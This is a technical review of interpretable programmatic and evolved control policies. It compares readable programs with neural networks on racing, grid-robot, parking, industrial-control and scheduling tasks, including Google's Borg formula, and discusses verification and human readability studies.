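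$$C ::= c_1P+c_2I+c_3D\qquad E ::= C\mid \text{if } B \text{ then } E \text{ else } E$$

A program E is either one controller C or a choice between programs based on a condition B. The condition tests whether a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings is above zero, or joins several such tests with "and" or "or". The search has to find the sensors, conditions and weights.

This is the published program for acceleration on Aalborg, the harder of two training tracks, in slightly simplified notation:

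```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*(sum of last five 0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*(sum of last five 0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position across the track, with 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges, so the "if" line checks whether the car is almost exactly in the middle. RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1.

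When the condition holds, the "then" line pushes the engine speed towards 0.44. If the engine has been running steadily at 0.42, the P term gives 3.97 × 0.02, or about 0.079, the I term adds 0.001 and the D term adds nothing, so the car accelerates gently. The "else" line has a target of 0.40, so at the same engine speed it gives −0.08 and the car eases off. The D term is easily the strongest in both lines, subtracting 0.49 if the engine speed rises by 0.01 in a single step.

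The two lines differ only in their target, so the "if" just adds 0.16 to the output when the car is centred. This makes little difference to lap times. When the team allowed no "if", the programs were 0.04 seconds a lap slower on the easier track, G-Track-1, and about six seconds slower on Aalborg.

A reader can also see that the program uses two of the 29 sensors and does not account for the road ahead. It just holds the engine speed near a target. The program for G-Track-1, the easier track, has the same form but higher engine-speed targets, 0.60 and 0.64.

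### How a neural network guided the search

Searching directly for the program with the best lap is difficult, because a small change to a program can turn a good lap into a crash. Verma and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to drive first and used it as a guide:

1. The network drives a lap, and the computer records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. The computer lists program forms that the grammar allows and that resemble the best program so far, starting with short ones.
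3. It tunes each form's constants until the outputs match the network's actions as closely as possible. For this it uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from earlier trials which values are worth trying next.
4. The best match drives a lap. It gets into positions that the network never reached, so the computer works out what the network would have done there and adds these cases to the records.
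5. The cycle repeats until the reward stops improving.

This procedure enumerates programs and tunes their constants. It has no population or crossover, so it is not genetic programming. Its results are therefore evidence about the language rather than about evolutionary search. When the team removed the PID structure and allowed any program in a more general language, twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish a race on either track. When they left out step 4, the search again found no program that could finish on either track. Without the network's guidance, the search found a program that took more than two minutes a lap on G-Track-1, but none that could finish on Aalborg.

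*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classifies this program as a surrogate, a readable model that imitates an opaque one. The program was distilled from a network, but it drives the car alone. Rudin's objection to imperfect imitations concerns explanations that people use alongside a black box. Here the program replaces the black box, so its departures from the network matter only if they affect how well it drives.

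### Slower on known tracks, safer on new ones

The program took 61.6 seconds a lap on G-Track-1, compared with 54.3 for the network. On Aalborg it took 2:39, 45% longer than the network's 1:50. The program steered much more smoothly than the network.

The programs and networks were also tested on four tracks that neither had trained on. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on each one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. The programs also performed better with faulty sensors. When the engine speed and track position readings failed half the time on G-Track-1, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21 metres. Verma and colleagues suggested that a well-designed grammar keeps a policy from fitting the training track too closely.

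These results rest on three training runs, which is few because TORCS does not behave identically even when the random seed is fixed. The follow-up paper, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), points out this variation and uses 25 seeds.

### The same networks with a more cautious reward

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs survived the new tracks because they were slow. To test this they left the network's design alone and changed its reward. With V for the car's speed, θ for the angle between car and track, and d for the distance from the centre line, the reward at each step is

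$$V\,\bigl(\beta\cos\theta-|\sin\theta|-|d|\bigr)$$

Speed multiplies the whole bracket, so going faster increases the reward whenever the bracket is positive. The original experiments used β = 1, so on the centre line, going faster increases the reward as long as the car points within 45° of the track's direction. Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5, which narrows this range to about 27°. With this setting, a car that points straight ahead loses reward by going faster once d exceeds 0.5 instead of 1.

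With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. For each training track, the percentage is the share of these successful networks that also finished the new track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
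| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Networks can therefore finish unseen tracks, and the original comparison confounded the form of the policy with its speed. The Aalborg networks were faster than the program on all three tracks. The networks were much harder to train, since more than half never completed G-Track-1 and 11 of 15 never completed Aalborg, but a user can spot these failures on the training track and discard those networks.

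Programs may still have some advantage, because all three finished G-Track-2, while about a quarter of the networks that had mastered G-Track-1 failed on it. But three runs are too few to be sure. If each program had only a 76% chance of finishing, all three would finish 44% of the time.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would also crash if the search made them as fast as the original networks. They did not test this, but it would be easy to test because anyone can make the published program drive faster by raising its two engine-speed targets.

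### Karel and the view of a few cells

Karel is a simulated robot that can move and turn on a grid and pick up or put down markers. In 2021 Trivedi and colleagues presented LEAPS, which writes programs for Karel in a small language with loops and conditions such as "front is clear". LEAPS first trains a network to compress random programs into vectors, then searches these vectors for one that decodes into a successful program. Some programs found using grids 8 or 12 cells wide still worked on 100-by-100 grids, where neural policies mostly failed.

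A Karel program can sense only whether the neighbouring cells are clear and whether a marker is present, whereas one of the networks received the whole grid, so a larger grid was a new kind of input for it. Another network, an LSTM, received the same limited information as the programs, but its memory made it harder to train.

Rajabpour and colleagues used a plain network with one small addition to the narrow view, the robot's last action. It needs this because the neighbouring cells look the same whether the robot is climbing a staircase or coming down. These are the average scores on the large grid, where 1 is a complete success:

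| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | LSTM, nearby cells | Plain network, nearby cells and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The plain network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two more. Every method failed on Harvester. In the maze, a robot that can see only the cells around it can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. This generalisation came from the robot's narrow view, which a network can also be given.

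Such a network is also less opaque than usual because a person could print its entire policy as a table. Its input consists of four yes-or-no sensor readings and one of five possible last actions, which gives only about 80 combinations.

### Parking in a tighter gap

The third comparison concerns a car leaving a parking space between two others. The programs are state machines, which switch between a few modes when certain conditions are met. In one mode the car drives forward and left until it is too close to the car in front, in another it drives back and right, and the two modes alternate until the way out is clear. Inala and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 and reported that it generalises better than neural policies. They trained on gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the parked cars and tested on tighter gaps of 11 to 12.

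When Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the experiment, both kinds of policy did badly on the test cases. The state machines solved 26% of the training cases and 16% of the test cases, while the networks solved 86% and 18%. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues read this as a slight advantage for programs, but the evidence is very weak. If each network also had a two-in-30 chance of solving every test case, all 15 would fail to do so about 36% of the time.

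### Where programs should still do better

Rajabpour and colleagues, who work on programmatic policies themselves, still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need a data structure that is hard for neural networks to learn, such as a stack or a queue. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works and the robot has to remember where it has been.

They applied FunSearch, the LLM-driven program search described earlier, to this task using Qwen 2.5-Coder. After 21 rounds it had written breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that finds the shortest path by keeping a queue of cells to explore. The program solved every maze tested, at the training size of 20 by 20 and at 100 by 100. A neural network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11 at those sizes.

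This comparison has the same flaw that the paper finds in earlier ones. The paper describes a robot that senses only the cells around it, but the winning program reads the full map of walls and the goal's position, and plans the route before the robot moves. Breadth-first search was also certainly in the language model's training data. The result shows that a general algorithm can be written as a short program that works on maps of any size. It is not known how well a network would do with the same map.

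### Control policies evolved by genetic programming

Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, designed the method in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* for industrial plants such as gas turbines. Operators of these plants can't let a learning system try out bad actions, but they do have records of past operation. The researchers trained neural networks on such records to predict how the plant responds. They then used genetic programming to evolve formulas to serve as policies, measuring each formula's fitness by the reward it earned in this simulated plant.

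Their hardest test was the industrial benchmark, a simulation that combines delays, noise and hidden variables typical of real plants. The policy adjusts three controls, called velocity, gain and shift, to keep fuel consumption and wear low. It can use six readings from each of the last 30 steps, 180 numbers in all. Model size is a weighted sum in which an addition counts as 1, a division as 2 and an "if" as 5. The neural policy would have a size of 43,617 by this measure.

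The neural policy usually did better than the formulas in the simulated plant where both had trained, but formulas of size 11 and above beat it on the benchmark itself. Hein and colleagues conclude that the neural policy had learned to exploit errors in the simulated plant, which a short formula is less able to do. They saw the same reversal in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Being less able to exploit such errors is a plausible advantage of small models, but the team trained only one neural policy for each task, and stopping its training earlier might have reduced the problem.

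They also tried evolving formulas to imitate the neural policy. This worked nearly as well on the simple task of getting an underpowered car up a hill, but failed completely on the industrial benchmark. Verma and colleagues had more success with imitation, but they chose the final program by how well it drove and added new cases as it drove.

Ten independent runs on the industrial benchmark produced similar formulas. The formula for shift always combined the value of shift two to four steps earlier with the setpoint, which is an outside demand such as the load on a power plant. An engineer can use this agreement as a hint about how to run the plant, which is harder to get from ten neural networks.

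More recent work covers simulated robots. Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024), in *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, compared two kinds of genetic programming, Cartesian and linear, with two leading neural methods, PPO and SAC. According to Wilson, the evolved policies equalled or beat both neural methods on four of eight robots, kept up with at least one of them on three, and fell clearly behind on the ant, which has the most complicated body. For a swimming robot with two joints, one evolved policy was

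$$t_1=\theta_2^3,\qquad t_2=4(v_y-\theta_1)-\theta_f$$

Here t₁ and t₂ are the turning forces on the joints, θ₁ and θ₂ the joint angles, θ_f the angle of the front segment, and v_y one component of the robot's velocity. The robot coordinates its stroke by having each joint respond to the other's angle. The search did not reward simplicity. When the team added a reward for it, the search found simpler policies but often missed the best ones.

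Vacher, Beuve and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* that, in earlier tests, evolved policies performed about as well as neural ones on robots with up to three actions to control, but neural ones did better as the number grew. Their own robot, a two-legged runner, has six. They placed five kinds of obstacle in its way and evolved a specialist policy for each. SAC, a neural method, never learned to climb the wall in five attempts and learned the jump only once, although it did well on the low tunnel. However, evolving the policies took a lot of simulation, since one generation of 1,000 policies, each tested three times for up to 1,000 steps, can use three million steps.

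They then evolved a single policy for all five obstacles. The best one reached 95% of the specialists' average score on the tunnel, 77% on stairs and 74% on the wall, but only 32% on the maze and 16% on the jump. It chooses between sets of movement formulas by comparing a few printed expressions, one of which is

$$p_0=\tan\bigl(-0.752\,(s_{17}+s_6)\bigr)$$

The input s₆ is the angle of the front shin, and s₁₇ is the number that identifies the obstacle. Vacher and colleagues call the decision flow fully interpretable. A reader can trace which formula the policy selects at each obstacle, but the tangent of a label plus an angle has no meaning. The policy would also stop working if someone numbered the obstacles differently.

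Evolved programs can also play simple video games from the screen image. *Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis* (Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 19.5 in Pong, 26.1 in Freeway and 172 in Bowling, compared with human averages of 14.6, 29.6 and 161. The best evolved runs reached 21, 28 and 223, while the best neural policies cited in the paper reached 21, 34 and over 200. The neural figures are best scores, so they are comparable only with the best evolved runs, and three games are a small sample.

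### Proving properties of a policy

Tests cover only the situations somebody tries, while a formal check proves that a property holds for every possible input. Formal checks are much easier when the policy is a short formula, and a person can do one by hand for the Aalborg program.

Verma and colleagues used automatic tools to prove that the acceleration output is smooth, changing by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if the recent changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006. Under that condition, the D term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29, the P term by 0.02 and the I term by almost nothing. Moving on or off the centre line switches between the two formulas, which adds or removes 0.16, so the total is about 0.48.

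They also proved that the acceleration output always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. They admit that these bounds are not very useful here, because the simulator limits every output to a much narrower range. Neither proof shows that the car will stay on the track, because that also depends on how the car responds, and the proofs cover only the program.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduces VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. For a cart balancing a pole, the researchers used a polynomial approximation of the motion to prove that the tree keeps the system stable from any state in a very small region, where every variable is within 0.03 of perfect balance. The only method they knew of that could prove the same for a neural network divided the region into pieces and checked each one. In ten minutes, it covered 10⁻¹⁵ of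 the region's volume.

Smaller policies are also faster to check. For two trees that both play perfect Pong, testing how much an input can change before the action changes took under three seconds for VIPER's smaller tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the larger one.

In 2018 Verma and colleagues could not verify their driving network, which had three layers of 600 units, while the leading tool had been tried on networks at most 300 units wide. Tools have since improved, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists several that check neural policies directly, though proofs become harder as the networks grow. *SMC-ES* (2026) combines an evolutionary method with statistical model checking, which derives guarantees on safety and performance from many simulations. Simulation works even if the policy is unreadable. Readable programs still make exact proofs easier,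 but they are no longer the only way to get a guarantee.

### Training a program without copying a network

A readable copy of a neural network can perform much worse than the original. In tests reported in *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026), a neural policy scored 283 at landing a simulated spacecraft, while the decision tree that VIPER extracted from it scored 164.

DiPRL trains the program itself, a chain of "if … then … else" rules whose conditions are weighted sums of the inputs. Gradient-based training, the method used for neural networks, needs smooth changes, but a program either contains a rule or does not. DiPRL therefore starts with a blend of programs of different lengths, each with a probability, and trains the probabilities and the weights together.

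At the end somebody has to pick one program from the blend. An earlier method, π-PRL, does this after training and throws away everything the other programs contributed. On an obstacle course for a simulated runner, its score fell from 250 to −849 at this step, and further training brought it back only to −444. DiPRL instead adds a penalty during training for being undecided. If p_d is the probability of a program with d levels, the penalty depends on the entropy

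$$H=-\sum_d p_d\log p_d$$

which is zero when one program has all the probability. Hu and colleagues prove that the share of the blend lost in the final choice is at most H. The pressure adjusts automatically, since deciding too early can fix a poor program. These are average rewards over three runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Neural policy (PPO) | Tree copied from it (VIPER) | π-PRL | DiPRL |
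|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-link arm | −62.6 | −67.8 | −89.4 | −79.9 |
| Car on a hill | −98.6 | −97.1 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |
| Runner with hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | −444 | 724 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | −657 | −997 | −224 | 220 |

Direct training avoided most of the loss on the door and landing tasks, although PPO still scored higher on the first four tasks. Copying a good network worked better than DiPRL on the arm and hill tasks. The large wins on the last two tasks are weaker evidence about networks in general, because PPO is known to do badly on those tasks.

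For balancing a pole on a cart, DiPRL found a program with one rule that gets the maximum score:

$$\text{push left if } -0.16-0.31x-2.1v-6.6\theta-2.3\omega>0,\ \text{otherwise push right}$$

Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and turning speed. When the pole leans right, the sum is negative, so the cart moves right, underneath it. The angle has the largest weight.

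Hu and colleagues have not tested whether people understand such programs. They warn that people may trust a readable policy too much, since a short program can still fail in conditions that were not part of its training. Their language also lacks loops and memory. On a task that needs them, such as the wide-corridor maze, DiPRL would produce a readable program that does not perform very well.

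## Scheduling rules for data centres and factories

Scheduling is a control problem in which each action is a choice from a list. For example, when a factory machine becomes free, a rule scores each waiting job and the job with the best score starts. The rule scores the remaining jobs again when the machine is next free. The scores only have to put the jobs in order, so a formula of a few symbols can be enough.

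*Investigation of the Generalisation Ability of Genetic Programming-evolved Scheduling Rules* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example PT/W, which is a job's processing time divided by its weight, or importance. The job with the lowest score goes first. Suppose job A takes 6 hours and has a weight of 4, so its score is 1.5. Job B takes 2 hours and has a weight of 1, so its score is 2. Job A starts first, although it takes three times as long.

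A reader can check that this is sensible. Whichever job runs second has to wait for the first. With processing times p and weights w, running A first costs w_B p_A in weighted waiting, and running B first costs w_A p_B. A should therefore go first when

$$w_B\,p_A<w_A\,p_B\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p_A}{w_A}<\frac{p_B}{w_B}$$

Here the two costs are 6 and 8. Now suppose A is due in 10 hours and B in 3. Running A first makes B five hours late, while running B first gets both done on time. PT/W can't account for this because it contains no due date. Genetic programming can search for a formula that uses due dates if its language includes them as a primitive.

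### A formula for Google's data centres

Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines, using a scheduling rule to rank the machines for each waiting job. Each job needs processor capacity (CPU) and memory. A machine with no free memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call that idle capacity stranded resources.

According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), Borg first used a variant of a method that does the opposite of packing jobs tightly, and later a hybrid meant to reduce gaps in resource use. Google DeepMind then applied AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch in which Gemini language models rewrite code, to the rule in production. The technical paper, *AlphaEvolve*, prints the result. Let c be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. Then

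$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the machine with the highest score comes first. For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, three machines might compare like this:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| B | 16 | 10 GB | 0.125 | 0.8 | −7.48 |
| C | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |

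Machine B comes last because the job would leave it with 14 free cores but only 2 GB of free memory. The two fractions in the formula prevent this kind of imbalance because their sum is smallest when c and m are equal, that is, when the job leaves the machine's free CPU and memory in the same proportion as before. The terms c and m then rank the emptier of A and C first.

The formula does the opposite of packing machines as full as possible. The published code calls c and m "residuals", which suggests what is left over after the job is placed, and a reader who trusted the names would conclude the reverse. The formula is short enough for a reader to catch this mistake, but only by working through the arithmetic.

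The AlphaEvolve team scored candidate rules in a simulator, using past snapshots of the workloads and capacity of Google's data centres. They then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It did better than the existing rule, so Google introduced it in all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. The rule had been in production for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

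Borg first selects the machines that can run a job, and the formula only ranks those, which limited the risk of the rollout. A bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Borg's placements also depend on other objectives, so nobody can predict them from the formula alone.

The team chose code over deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have ranked the machines. They say the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The paper gives no figures for the neural alternative and does not describe how it was built or tuned, so this is weak evidence that a formula beats a network at this task. The 0.7% is also Google's own figure, reported without a range or an explanation of how the team separated the rule's effect from other changes.

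AlphaEvolve writes general-purpose code, so no grammar forced the Borg rule to be short. The rule is probably short because the task requires a function that takes only four numbers and returns one. In the same paper, AlphaEvolve changed several parts of a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods, over 15 mutations. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of its later chip circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of processors.

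That remark appears in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which describes later uses but gives no new figure for Borg. It reports that AlphaEvolve took two days, instead of months, to find rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, and that its rules for reorganising stored data in the Spanner database cut excess writing by 20%. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4%. Google made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). InfoQ (2026) notes that all the performance figures in the release announcement come from Google or its customers, and that there are no independent benchmarks.

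### Evolved rules for factories

Factory scheduling is one of the oldest uses of genetic programming. In a job shop, each job passes through several machines in its own order, and new jobs keep arriving. Researchers use each candidate formula to schedule jobs in a simulated factory, and take a measure such as average lateness as its fitness. Evolved rules have a mixed record against rules designed by hand. *EvoSpeak* summarises the early work as a consistent success, but Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which rules evolved on fixed sets of jobs did worse than hand-made rules once jobs arrived at random.

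Zhu and colleagues evolved pairs of formulas for factories in which several machines can do the same operation. One formula chooses the machine and the other chooses the next job. An example of the first kind is

$$\text{WIQ}+\text{NIQ}\times\text{PT}$$

where WIQ is the amount of work in a machine's queue, NIQ is the number of operations in it, and PT is the time the new operation would take there. The machine with the lowest value gets the operation. The language has four arithmetic operations, maximum and minimum, and inputs that describe jobs and machines. Each run kept 500 pairs for 100 generations. Formulas could have a depth of up to 8, which allows 511 nodes, so an evolved formula can be far longer than these examples.

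The team wanted to know whether a rule still works when the factory changes. They trained rules on simulated factories with 5,000 jobs and different numbers of machines, and tested each rule on all of them. The table shows the average weighted lateness over 30 runs, where lower is better:

| Machines in the test | Trained on 2 machines | Trained on 10 | Trained on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 639 | 690 | 1,003 |
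| 10 | 550 | 381 | 514 |
| 50 | 1,036 | 73 | 61 |

In a 50-machine factory, rules trained on two machines made jobs 17 times as late as rules trained for that factory. With fewer machines, queues are longer and jobs compete more, so the rules learn from situations that rarely occur in the larger factory. Changing the number of jobs mattered much less. In 100-job tests, rules trained on 5,000 jobs had a lateness of 280, compared with 298 for rules trained on 100 jobs, because a longer simulation contains more decisions to learn from.

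Reading a formula doesn't reveal this weakness. For example, WIQ + NIQ × PT doesn't show how many machines were in the factory it was trained on, so a manager who adds machines has to test the rule again in a simulation.

Language models now also write dispatching rules. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), language model agents write a rule and run their own experiments on it before submitting it for scoring. On job shop scheduling and bin packing, they produced better programs than identical agents that could not experiment. Each run scored about 90 candidates, compared with about 50,000 in each of Zhu and colleagues' runs. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the agents also run their own simulations.

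### ProRL: a program that switches between rules

Factories already use simple dispatching rules, but no single rule is best in every situation. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), who also developed DiPRL, present ProRL, which learns when to use each rule. Its language has the same if-then-else form as the race car's, with five standard dispatching rules in place of the feedback controllers. One rule chooses the job that arrived first, and the others choose the job with the shortest next operation, the most operations left, the most work left, or the fewest operations left. Each condition again tests a weighted sum, here of five readings. A is the share of machines that are free, and O is the share of operations that could start now. L, J and S measure imbalance as (largest − smallest)/largest: L for the load on the machines, J for the work left in each job, and S for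 the lengths of the unscheduled operations.

The search starts from one program and makes ten variants by replacing random parts. It tunes the weights of each by Bayesian optimisation, keeps the best program and repeats. This resembles genetic programming with mutation only. The paper prints one result:

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{if } 1.00+0.79L-0.84A+1.20O-0.84J-1.84S>0\text{: most work left}\\&\text{else if } {-1.11}-0.24L+1.66A+1.35O-1.98J+1.46S>0\text{: fewest operations left}\\&\text{else: shortest next operation}\end{aligned}$$

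When L = 0.5, A = 0.5, O = 0.3, J = 0.4 and S = 0.6, the first sum is −0.105 and the second is 0.089, so the program starts the job with the fewest operations left. If S falls to 0.5, the first sum rises to 0.079, and the program starts the job with the most work left. These two rules often pick opposite jobs. An operator can check the switch with a pocket calculator, but would find it hard to say why it should happen at that point. Hu and colleagues suggest that when operation lengths vary a lot, favouring the job with the most work left can tie up machines with long operations.

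The program also uses "fewest operations left", a rule that does badly alone. It was the worst of the five on 13 of the 16 problem sizes in the main comparison, but the search found situations in which it helps.

The comparison uses standard job shop problems and scores each method by the gap between its finishing time and the best known one, so lower is better. PPO here is a neural network that switches between the same five rules. The "best network" column gives the lowest score that the paper lists for four other neural methods, which build or improve the schedule directly. CP-SAT is a conventional solver with a one-hour time limit.

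| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO | ProRL | Best network | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

ProRL beat PPO on all 16 problem sizes, partly because the reward arrives only when the whole schedule is finished. This makes it hard for PPO to learn which choices were good, whereas ProRL needs only the final result. ProRL did less well against the networks that build schedules directly, at least one of which came closer to the best known solution on 13 of the 16 sizes.

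Hu and colleagues trained ProRL and PPO separately on each problem and scored them on that same problem. The results therefore measure how good a schedule the search can find in thousands of attempts at one fixed list of jobs, but not how well the printed program would handle new jobs, which is what a factory would want from a reusable rule. For a fixed list, CP-SAT gave better schedules on 15 of the 16 problem sizes, although it produces a schedule but no readable rule.

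Training on 10,000 simulated schedules took ProRL an average of 1,322 seconds and PPO 4,220 seconds. With only 100 schedules, ProRL trained in 51 seconds and still beat the fully trained PPO on all 16 sizes.

Hu and colleagues limited programs to a depth of 4 because large ones are hard to understand. Even so, a full program of that depth has 15 conditions with six numbers each, although a separate limit on length may prevent the search from reaching it. The printed example has two conditions and 12 numbers. They proved that the best possible program gets closer to the best possible policy as depth increases, if similar situations have similar values and each condition splits a region of situations into parts that are smaller by a fixed factor. They did not try other depths, so the accuracy lost to this limit is unknown.

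The vocabulary is another limit. On a small problem with six jobs and six machines, ProRL, PPO and the best single rule all finished 7.3% above the optimum. Switching between these five rules may not be able to produce the best schedule for this problem, in which case more training would not help.

### What an operator gains

The most direct evidence that operators want readable rules comes from a port company. For *Genetic Programming with Reinforcement Learning Trained Transformer for Real-World Dynamic Scheduling* (2025), Chen, Qu and colleagues worked with Ningbo-Zhoushan Port on sending trucks to containers. They report that the company preferred evolved expressions, which its staff could understand and modify, to policies from reinforcement learning. This preference was one reason they used a Transformer trained by reinforcement learning to write and improve formulas instead of choosing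 actions itself. But they present the preference as an impression from the collaboration, without a survey or a record of staff edits.

A manager could replace "shortest next operation" in the ProRL program with "first come, first served" by changing one line. The edited program might no longer work well, because the search tuned the weights for the original rules. None of these studies tested how well a rule worked after operators edited it.

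*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example of debugging. The researchers had a language model write rules for accepting requests into a batch on a graphics processor, where space is limited and the rule does not know how many requests are still to come. Rules selected for their average result beat "first come, first served" by 29.8% on average but did worse on 7.5% of the request streams. The researchers plotted these failures and found that most were on short streams. They found the cause in the code, which estimated how many requests were still to come and turned down low-value ones to save room. When a stream ended early, that room stayed empty.

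The team found the fault by measurement, worked out its cause by reading the rule, and fixed it by changing the fitness function. For each stream, they computed the difference between the new rule's result and the old rule's, then scored the new rule by the average of the worst 5% of these differences. If that average is an improvement, the overall average must be one too.

| Rule | Average gain | Streams that got worse | Average change on the worst 5% |
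|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for average gain | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Selected for the worst 5% | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
| Designed by people | 6.2% | none | 2.4% better |

With the safer rules, the average gain was less than half as large. The 0.7% for Borg is also an average, and Google has not published how many of its data centres, if any, did worse with the new formula.

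These results also show that a reader can predict little from a rule. Anyone can work out which of two machines Borg's formula ranks higher, but each placement changes the free capacity available to the next job, so the total effect of millions of placements has to be simulated. Karimi and colleagues also base their guarantees on testing. They run the finished rule on new workloads and calculate a statistical bound. In 24 of 35 searches, the bound established with 99% confidence that the new rule was an improvement.

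For ProRL, Hu and colleagues plot 20,000 sampled decisions, in which the three rules form separate clusters. They call this "policy verification", but the plot only makes the program's behaviour easier to see. It does not prove any property of the program, such as that it never uses a certain rule when most machines are free.

A ProRL program of depth 4 checks at most four conditions per decision, which takes 20 multiplications, while the PPO network, with two layers of 64 units, needs 4,736. Both must also compute the five readings and run the chosen dispatching rule. Hu and colleagues did not time either one, but even a small computer can do a few thousand multiplications in well under a millisecond, so the difference would hardly matter on a factory floor where operations take minutes. It could matter more in a data centre, where a scheduler may have to score many machines for every job,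 but Google has not published running times for its formula or for the neural alternative.

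## Can people read evolved models?

Most studies have measured readability by counting the parts of a model, or have relied on the developers' own reading of it. La Cava's team, for example, noticed the odd calcium threshold in their blood pressure rule, but they had built the rule themselves. The organisers of the 2022 symbolic regression competition asked an outsider to judge formulas, but she was only one expert, and she rated how much she trusted them. To find out whether people can read evolved models, researchers have to give formulas to readers and check what the readers get right.

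Readers need to be able to work out a model's output and analyse its parts, and researchers can test these two abilities separately. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input, and decomposable if a person can analyse each part, such as one input or one weight, on its own. A weighted sum of 300 inputs is decomposable because each weight has a clear effect, but hardly anyone could calculate its output by hand.

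### A readability score learned from 334 people

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested both abilities with an online quiz. They generated 1,000 random formulas from arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each participant answered eight multiple-choice questions, four on each ability, and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4. The team recruited participants through university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and received 334 responses.

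One simulatability question is what (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) equals when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost −1, so the answer is about −41. A decomposability question is how 5√sin(x − 3.14) behaves as x goes from −1 to 1. The formula is bounded where it is defined, but for positive x the sine is negative and has no real square root, so the formula is undefined over half the range.

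The team grouped the answers by four features of the formula. For each group they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then fitted a linear model to the 73 groups that had at least ten answers:

$$\text{readability (\%)}=79.1-0.2\,n-0.5\,o-3.4\,f-4.5\,c$$

Here n is the number of nodes, o is the number of operations, and f is the number of operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The last feature, c, is the number of these other operations that are applied directly to one another, as in sin(cos(x)).

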